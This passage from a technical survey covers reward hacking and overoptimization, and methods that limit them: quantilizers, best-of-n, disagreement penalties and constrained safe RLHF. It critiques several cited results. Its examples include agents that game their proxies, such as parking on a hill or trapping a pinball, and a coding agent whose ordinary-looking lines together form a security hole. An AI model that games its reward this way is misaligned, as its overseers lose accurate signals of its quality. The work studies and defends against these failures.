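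$$\Delta_{\text{rank}} = \text{rank}_{\text{main}} - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m \ne \text{main}} \text{rank}_m$$

Apart from ties, this is GARDO's measure multiplied by the batch size. Astrolabe applies the penalty only to clips above a threshold, which it sets so that a certain share of the positive differences lies above it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward $R^*$, given the proxy reward $\hat R$:

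$$E_\pi[R^*] \ge E_\pi[\hat R] - \epsilon_{\text{safe}} - \pi(\mathcal U)\left(\epsilon_{\text{risk}} + 2R_{\max}\sqrt{L}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of flagged clips, $\pi(\mathcal U)$ is how often the policy produces them, and $L$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on them. The true reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is the largest error on unflagged clips, and $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is the average error on flagged clips under the reference policy. If $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.1, $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.5, $R_{\max}$ is 1, $L$ is 0.04 and the policy produces flagged clips 10% of the time, the true reward is at most 0.19 below the proxy reward.

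The bound depends heavily on $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ being small, which requires every unflagged clip to have nearly the right score. An exploit that all the reward models score highly would violate that condition without being flagged. The proof also needs a limit on the proxy reward, but the theorem states one only for the true reward.

An experiment with different penalties gave these results:

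| KL penalty | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.67 | 1.74 | −0.068 |
| All clips, weight 0.0001 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 0.012 |
| All clips, weight 0.0005 | 10.28 | 1.68 | 0.028 |
| Flagged clips only | 10.84 | 1.80 | 0.065 |

The selective penalty has the best score in every column, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. That run also updated the reference model during training, and no run combined those updates with a penalty on all clips. The figures for the run with no penalty are identical to those from another experiment in the paper that left out the text-alignment reward. If both rows describe the same run, its poor text alignment probably came from the missing reward, not the missing penalty. All three columns also report rewards used in training. On VBench, a separate benchmark, the full method raised the total score from 84.04 to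 84.46, but the comparison of penalties doesn't include VBench.

### When the highest scores are the most disputed

Whether penalizing disagreement amounts to tightening the constraint at high scores depends on how one measures disagreement. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance for every output, the variance among their scores is statistically independent of the mean score. A variance penalty then subtracts the same amount, on average, at every mean score.

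Comparing a main proxy with auxiliary models gives a different result. In the earlier example where gold reward and noise had equal variance, an output that scores $s$ on the proxy scores only $s/2$ on average on another model with independent errors. The gap widens as the score rises, so most flagged outputs come from near the top. GARDO's uncertainty can't exceed 0.3 for an image that beats only 30% of its batch on the proxy, but it can be almost 1 for the top image. GARDO and Astrolabe therefore partly tighten the constraint at high proxy scores, but they exempt outputs that the other models also rate highly.

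Proxy scores and disagreement between reward models tend to rise together during training. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked a policy's summaries. The similarity fell as training raised the proxy reward, and it fell furthest under weak KL penalties. But the summaries were also becoming less like the preference data, and that alone could explain the disagreement.

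When every reward model makes the same mistake, a bad answer can score highly with little disagreement. All the ensemble members gave the list-formatted answers high scores, so a penalty on disagreement would not have discouraged them. A limit based on score or distance could at least have slowed their spread. Shared mistakes may also explain why the ensembles in Coste and colleagues' experiments still needed a small KL penalty, since their members had the same pretraining and data.

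## Is sampling from the top fraction of scores safer than taking the highest?

Penalizing disagreement between reward models helps only if the models score an exploit differently. Quantilizers don't depend on such differences. They choose at random among many high-scoring outputs, which limits the expected damage from every exploit, including those nobody has thought of.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in *Quantilizers*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often a reference policy takes each one. If the reference policy imitates people, who rarely crash markets, then crashing the market stays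 rare even if it earns the highest proxy reward.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose each output $y$ has a hidden cost $c(y)$, which is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true reward and is never negative. The quantilizer makes outputs in the top fraction $1/q$ times as likely as before and drops the rest, so its probability $Q(y)$ is never more than $\pi_0(y)/q$. The expected cost is therefore

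$$E_Q[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y) = \frac{E_{\pi_0}[c]}{q}$$

The proof uses nothing about $c$ except that it isn't negative, so the designer doesn't have to know which outputs are costly.

Taylor also shows that no other policy with this guarantee gets more proxy reward. If a policy made some output more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, the guarantee would fail when that output was the only harmful one. Within that limit, a policy gets the most proxy reward by raising the probability of the highest-scoring outputs as far as it can.

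For a case where the bound helps, suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One output in 10,000 is an exploit that the proxy overrates by 100 points, and the proxy is accurate for the rest. On average, the proxy then overrates the reference policy's outputs by 0.01 points.

| q | Average proxy reward | Highest possible cost | Guaranteed true reward |
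|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

If the exploit scores highest, a policy that always takes the top output loses the 100 points every time. The quantilizer with q = 2.5% is guaranteed to average at least 1.94.

Now suppose the exploit loses a million points, and the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts. The average loss under the reference policy is 1, so at q = 1% the bound allows an average loss of 100, while the gain is less than 3. No value of q guarantees a positive reward. The quantilizer is still far safer than a maximizer, since it produces the exploit at most once in 10,000 attempts, but the bound is no reason to use it instead of the reference policy.

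### Errors in both directions

A proxy can also underrate outputs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if it underrates them by up to $c$ points, the guaranteed reward falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$. With $c = 1$ and $q = 10\%$, that is 9 points. This worst case can occur even if the proxy is right on average. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's outputs are one point better than their scores and the other 10% are nine points worse. The errors average to zero under the reference policy, but the overrated outputs could be the top-scoring tenth.

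Carey shows that if the proxy's errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the reference policy has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate outputs only by a limited amount but underrate them without limit, either copying or maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so a reinforcement learning agent parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

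On all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than the agents that maximized the proxy. But they did clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task at q = 1%, and somewhat worse with the car and in pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theory gives a guarantee, but it had just 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games.

### States that report a false reward

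*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move among states, in some of which the observed reward is false. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

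Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose a fraction $f$ of states is corrupt, and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states report a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most $f/(1-\delta)$, so the expected true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt f$, which guarantees a reward of $(1-\sqrt f)^2$. The guaranteed reward is 0.94 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.47 if 10% are. An agent that maximizes the reported reward may get almost no true reward in either case.

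The guarantee depends on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that reports a slightly higher reward. An agent that chooses among actions, favoring those with higher reported rewards, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' agent instead chooses between the two states and picks the good one half the time. Taylor's version would do no better than the first agent if its reference policy tried all 100 actions equally often.

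The agent ran on a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile with a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. The table compares the agent's average true reward over 100 runs with that of Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximize reported reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
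|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With two or four goals, the results are close to the 0.60 and 0.72 that a random choice among the high-reward tiles would give. With one goal, every threshold should have given about 0.45, because the goal and the corrupt tile both have reported rewards above 0.8, so those runs must not have followed the rule as defined. Individual runs also differ widely from the averages, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there.

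### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

Best-of-N offers the same kind of protection. Suppose we draw N outputs from the reference policy and pick at random among the k with the highest proxy rewards. Each draw is a given output $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and any given draw is picked with probability at most $1/k$. So $y$ is at most $N/k$ times as likely to be picked as it is under the reference policy. This procedure is best-of-N when k = 1, and approximately a quantilizer with q = k/N when N is large. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% therefore have the same bound on expected cost, 100 times the reference policy's.

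The quantilizer makes every output in the top 1% exactly 100 times as likely as before, while best-of-100 does so only at the very top. Best-of-100 makes an output at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and one at the 95th only 0.6 times as likely. In 37% of cases, none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%, so best-of-100 selects an output from below it.

Although best-of-100 favors the highest scores within the top 1%, the quantilizer is more aggressive overall. Its KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. It also picks from the top 0.1% slightly more often. The table adds a quantilizer and a constant KL penalty with the same divergence as best-of-100, again assuming normally distributed proxy rewards.

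| Rule | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Average proxy reward | Share from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 2.67 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2.7% | 3.6 | 37 | 2.31 | 3.7% |
| Constant KL penalty | 3.6 | No limit | 2.69 | 34% |

If exploits fill the top 0.1% of the scale, the quantilizer with q = 2.7% produces them about a ninth as often as the KL penalty does, and its proxy reward is 0.38 points lower. Sampling from the top fraction is therefore much safer than pushing a policy toward the highest score it can reach, but it isn't safer than taking the highest of 1/q draws.

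A quantilizer works much like a hard cap at the top of the scale, because it doesn't use the proxy's ranking within the top fraction.

A designer who thought that errors were concentrated at the very top could also exclude those outputs. Sampling between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, rather than from the whole top 1%, lowers the average proxy reward only from 2.67 to 2.59 and removes any exploits in the top 0.1%. But if the top 0.1% are the best outputs, it removes those instead.

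### When more draws start to hurt

If $g(u)$ is the average true reward of outputs at proxy percentile $u$, best-of-n earns

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As n grows, this average depends on outputs ever closer to the top. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the slope of $g$ at the very top therefore determines the eventual effect of drawing more outputs. If true reward falls there, more draws eventually lower the average, and if it rises there, they eventually raise the average, even if they lower it at first.

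They also claim, wrongly, that the true reward of best-of-n can change direction only once as n grows, whatever the shape of $g$. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward then rises from 0.40 for a single draw to 0.61 for best-of-3, falls to 0.05 for best-of-50, and rises again to almost 1 for best-of-10,000. The claim does hold if $g$ changes direction at most once.

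This matters for HedgeTune, their method for choosing how strongly to select. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and calculates the selection strength at which the expected true reward stops rising. If there are several turning points, it may choose the wrong one. The true scores can come from a stronger but more expensive judge, but HedgeTune will then miss any exploit that also fools the judge.

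HedgeTune can choose n, or it can adjust a gentler rule called soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. At λ = 0 it picks at random, which reproduces the reference policy, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. With many draws, it approximates the best policy for a constant KL penalty with β = 1/λ. However, no output can become more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

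For soft best-of-n, the right λ is the one at which proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs the rule picks. When λ is lower, higher-scoring picks still have higher true reward on average, so selecting harder helps, but when λ is higher, they have lower true reward on average.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. When the two rewards differed only in the top 5% of responses, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

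They then used proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Soft selection with a well-chosen λ kept the true reward at its peak in cases where best-of-n overoptimized. When the proxy consistently favored worse responses, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. But a developer with enough true scores to choose λ could also use them to choose n, and a smaller n takes less compute.

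### Discounting unfamiliar outputs

Other researchers try to identify the overrated outputs instead of weakening selection in general. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) describe an earlier pessimistic method of this kind, which Audrey Huang and colleagues, including Block, proposed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). It uses rejection sampling to keep the selected outputs close to the reference policy, as measured by the χ² divergence. Yu and colleagues say that its performance doesn't decline as the number of draws grows, but that it rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They consider it too conservative because it penalizes every unusual output, including the good ones.

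Their own method, caution, lowers the scores of individual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts well on responses like these and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so its error indicates how unusual a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward. Some reinforcement learning researchers reward prediction errors instead, to encourage agents to explore new situations.

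Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the network only on grade-school math, then tested it on new grade-school math questions, harder math and a mixed set of reasoning problems. The table gives percent accuracy at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

| Selection by | Grade-school math, best | At 512 | Harder math, best | At 512 | Mixed reasoning, best | At 512 |
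|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On grade-school math at 512 draws, caution is 9.6 points better than the proxy reward. Yu and colleagues report a larger gain of 15.5% because they compare caution at its best with the proxy reward at 512 draws and give the difference as a relative gain. They also write that caution kept improving with more draws, but it lost 1.5 points between its peak and 512 draws.

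Surprisingly, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model (the middle row) did almost as well as caution on grade-school math and better on the other two sets. The reward model was apparently a poor guide on these problems, while the policy's typical responses were more often right. Formatting may explain part of this. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required answer line, and caution ranked it 996th.

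Familiarity has to be measured with the right features. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9% at best, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same experiment. A larger predictor also did slightly worse, probably because it learned to predict the features of unusual responses too.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

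Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in robot control by testing best-of-n and soft selection on a simulated robot arm. The policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the arm carried out the one with the best predicted score for safety and progress. The researchers gave the simulator three kinds of error. One put object positions off by about 10 centimeters, and the other two made the arm's predicted response to commands too weak or too strong.

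Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate simulator, but only to 47.0% on average with the faulty ones. Selection with the faulty simulators also did harm on some tasks. In one, which the researchers chose because it showed the effect strongly, the arm violated a safety rule in 4 of 10 runs with 5 candidates and 8 of 10 with 50.

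The next table compares taking the top-scoring candidate with soft selection, both with 75 candidates. For each kind of error, it uses the soft-selection setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight. All figures are percentages.

| Simulator's error | Safely completed, top score | Safely completed, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
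| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, which may overstate the effect. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the gains of about 4 points in safe completion are only about 1.5 standard errors, and the researchers tried four settings for each simulator error. Two of the results from sampling the top fraction also beat the 49.8% achieved by taking the top score from an accurate simulator. Either luck contributed, or the accurate score is also a flawed proxy because it covers only the next five steps.

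Softer selection can't remove errors that the simulator doesn't detect. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that chose the movement with the most predicted progress among those with no predicted violation. When positions were noisy, the number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Larger pools more often contained a dangerous movement that looked both safe and useful.

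### The reference policy has to be safe

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the reference policy. If 2% of the reference policy's outputs are exploits and they score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces only exploits. The guarantee is useful only if harmful outputs, weighted by how much harm they do, are much rarer than q.

Randomness alone does not protect against bad incentives. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that tendencies to seek power arise under many decision-making procedures, not only maximization. MIRI's argument that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources depends on the reference policy rarely doing so. A system content with good results might also build a maximizer to get them, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if the reference policy rarely does.

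### Repeated choices

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes 20 choices in a row and picks each from the top half, each choice becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 20 can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. If the harms from the separate choices add up, the expected total is still at most twice the reference policy's. But sometimes the harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, a coding agent could write 20 lines that are all ordinary but together open a security hole.

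One remedy is to apply the rule to whole sequences. The agent draws complete sequences of 20 choices and picks from the top half, so no sequence becomes more than twice as likely. This weakens selection considerably. If each choice has an independent, normally distributed proxy reward with standard deviation 1, selecting among whole sequences raises the total by 3.6 points, compared with 16 for selecting at every step.

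Repeated training also weakens the limit. If developers train the policy on the outputs that a quantilizer selected and then use it as the next reference policy, after three rounds at q = 10% an output can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was originally. This happens because, as with reference resets, each round limits the increase in an output's probability only relative to the round before.

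### The cost in performance

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a developer can easily approximate one with a language model by drawing 1,000 responses and picking one of the ten highest-scoring at random. The loss in performance is a more serious obstacle.

Sampling from the top fraction sometimes lowers the score only a little. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they estimate that a quantilizer could choose among many winning strategies by giving up about 20% of the score.

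Sampling from the top fraction loses much more when the best output is both rare and correct. If the reference policy writes the best solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% writes it at most once in 10,000. In the discovery problems described earlier, where a program could verify a new record, that limit would have removed almost all of the benefit of searching.

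## How does safe reinforcement learning limit the pursuit of a high score?

A quantilizer limits harm without measuring it, whereas safe reinforcement learning scores each output for cost as well as reward. With $c(y)$ as the cost and τ as the limit on its average, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[c] \le \tau$$

A high score is no reason to hold an output back here, and no reason to let it through either.

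### A price that adjusts

The usual solution is to charge for cost at a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training then maximizes the average of $r - \lambda c$, minus the KL penalty. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for any fixed λ the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, and that its average cost never rises as λ goes up. The right price can therefore be found by trial and correction:

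$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(E_\pi[c] - \tau)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and down while it has room to spare.

The three outputs from the earlier example have reference probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and scores of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. Suppose the highest-scoring output is harmful and has a cost of 1, the other two have a cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.02. The average cost then equals the probability that the policy produces the harmful output. In the table, η = 50 and the policy reaches its optimum before each update.

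| Updates so far | λ | Top output's share | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.1% | 4.1 points over |
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.8% | 1.2 points under |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.5% | 0.5 points under |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.9% | 0.1 points under |
| 4 | 1.15 | 2.0% | At the limit |

The score doesn't appear in the update to λ, but it affects where λ settles. If the harmful output scored 5 instead of 2, its share would rise to 29% with λ fixed at 1.15. An adjustable λ would rise to 4.15 and bring the share back to 2%. An exploit that scored 5 and had no measured cost would receive no penalty in either case.

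The updates don't always settle. With η = 150 in the same example, the harmful output's share keeps jumping between 0.1% and 4.7%, although it averages 2% over the run. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) show in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that when the policy and the multiplier update together, they can circle the solution even with small steps. The standard guarantees cover only the average over training, but developers deploy the last policy. To damp the cycling, Li, Ju and Shroff base each update on a prediction of the next gradient.

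### Safe RLHF and its average limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

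The researchers first wrote the constraint as a limit on every possible response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. Under an average limit, a policy can offset harmful responses by making safe ones even safer. For example, if 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 19, the average is zero and the policy passes.

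The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with fresh preference data each time and adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The new data and prompts probably account for some of the improvement. To test the effect of adjusting the multiplier during training, the researchers compared it with seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. At values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above, training sacrificed one goal for the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still performed worse than the adjustable multiplier.

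That last result is a little surprising, because in theory some fixed λ does as well as one updated during training. In the example, fixing λ at 1.15 gives exactly the policy that the updates find. Either the best fixed value lay between those tested, or changing λ during training helped the policy get closer to its optimum.

### Attempts at a firmer limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable price and charge only for the excess:

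$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; E_\pi[c]-\tau\big)$$

With this rectified penalty, setting λ too high matters less. In the example, any λ above 1.15 leaves the harmful output at exactly 2%, because the penalty applies only above the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty with λ = 10 would nearly eliminate it. Setting λ too low still fails, because the policy will exceed the limit if the extra reward is greater than the penalty. To keep the excess below ε, λ must be at least the full range of possible rewards divided by ε. (The theorem by Pandit and colleagues uses the largest absolute reward instead, which is only half the range if rewards can be equally negative.) With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial without using the reward's range, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover their trained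 model. They also acknowledge that the limit still applies to the average and not to each response.

In comparisons of harmlessness, human evaluators preferred the researchers' model 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. The researchers had replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test after training. The method measures the average cost of the trained policy's responses to held-out prompts, then calculates an upper bound on the true average that should hold with a chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose 4,000 responses have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% upper bound is then −0.30, which passes a limit of zero. With 400 responses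 and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is 0.14, and the model fails. To make a pass more likely, training uses a pessimistic estimate of the cost, which is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have no failures in about 4% of such experiments, so the result is reasonable evidence that the method keeps to the allowed rate. In single runs at five stricter limits, ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, while the new method met all five.

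The bound assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 10,000 and the rest are as before. The true average is then about 0.5, well over the limit. But about two thirds of 4,000-response samples would contain no such response, and the model usually passes on those samples.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Ideally, the trained policy would have a lower cost at every quantile, from its safest responses to its most harmful. Since that is hard to enforce, they require a minimum total improvement:

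$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$. They report fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a separate benchmark, with competitive helpfulness.

As written, though, the constraint counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's responses cost 1 and the other 1% cost 10. A new policy lowers the first group's cost to 0 and raises the second's to 1,000. This counts as an improvement of 0.99, even though the average cost rises from 1.09 to 10. An ordinary limit on the average would have ruled this policy out. The researchers also propose giving the highest quantiles more weight, which would help because a policy could then achieve most of the required improvement only by reducing its worst costs.

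### Holding the proxy at its peak

A multiplier can also limit the proxy reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for the "proxy point", the proxy score beyond which gold reward falls. They train the policy to reach that score and stay there.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the line's wording matched the human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was an average of other metrics of text quality and diversity. When they optimized either proxy alone, the gold score rose and then fell. Because the two proxies are correlated, the gold score peaked at different proxy values when both were optimized together. The researchers located this joint peak by fitting a surface to the results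 of several runs.

Their best method then keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each proxy at its threshold. Each proxy has a multiplier that, unlike a penalty weight on harm, can be negative. The multiplier rises when the proxy is below its threshold, pushing the score up, and falls when the proxy is above it, which can push the score back down.

This method and a variant that only required the proxies to reach their thresholds both outperformed PPO trained on a fixed mix of the two proxies, when each method had the same number of preliminary tuning runs. The best method was also more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Moving the thresholds 10% in either direction made the results worse. Lower thresholds sped up early progress but left the policy at a lower final level, while higher thresholds led to overoptimization.

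With a single proxy, the equal-budget argument implies that the constraint only selects a constant β. In the three-output example, holding the average score at 0.32 gives the same policy as β = 1, in which the top output has a probability of 6.1%. Unlike a cap on the reward, the threshold limits the average score but not individual high scores. The multipliers provide a way to find the right strength during training and, with several proxies, the right balance between them.

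The method needs gold evaluations to find the thresholds. To make this more efficient, Moskovitz and colleagues used periodic gold evaluations to search for the thresholds within a single run, twice as long as an ordinary one. This search did well, but they note that the range of workable thresholds was small, so it may have started near good thresholds.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used constrained PPO as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* and found that it kept the proxy reward near its threshold while the gold reward continued to change. Gao and colleagues had already found that the same proxy score can correspond to different gold rewards, depending on how the policy reached it. A threshold on the score alone can't detect a policy that keeps the same average score while replacing good outputs with exploits.

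### Staying within the reward model's data

Dai, Chen and colleagues restrict which responses the policy may use to get a high score, without capping the score itself. They train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. They call a token unsupported if it would essentially never come next in that data, and a response unsupported if it contains any such token.

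Whether a response is supported predicts the proxy's errors fairly well. The researchers collected responses from their training runs and paired each with one from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. This is some of the best evidence that unfamiliar outputs cause overoptimization, but it isn't conclusive. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on and proxy scores rose, so the higher scores could explain part of the difference.

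The method changes the value function, which predicts how much reward will follow each token. If $b(a\,|\,s)$ is the probability of token $a$ after text $s$ in the reward model's data, the target for the token's value is

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a\,|\,s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $a'$ the next token the policy picks, γ the discount on later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ the lowest possible value. An unsupported token gets the worst value however highly the reward model scores the finished response. Once the policy avoids such tokens, all other values are the same as in ordinary training. Dai, Chen and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

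They tested it on Alpaca-7B, using proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model with 8 billion. At all three proxy sizes, it reached a higher gold reward than PPO with and without a KL penalty, constrained PPO and two ensemble methods. Most of these baselines overoptimized. Its gold reward also kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall, which suggests that distance from the reference policy is a crude substitute for distance from the reward model's data.

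The method can't correct errors in that data. For example, the list-formatted answers that the reward-model ensembles overrated could consist entirely of supported tokens, because the preference data contained some lists. Dai, Chen and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy usually looks sensible for ordinary behavior. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy serves as the reference policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but still exceeds the base policy's is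 overoptimized, but it doesn't count as reward hacking.

In the three-output example with an exploit worth −1, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.58 under the reference policy, so the proxy qualifies. The weakening rule produced reward hacking because it lowered the average true reward from 0.08 to −0.05, whereas the constant penalty avoided it by raising the average to 0.14.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the change in true reward. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta \tilde R$ are the changes in average true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the rewards' standard deviations under the base policy, then

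$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

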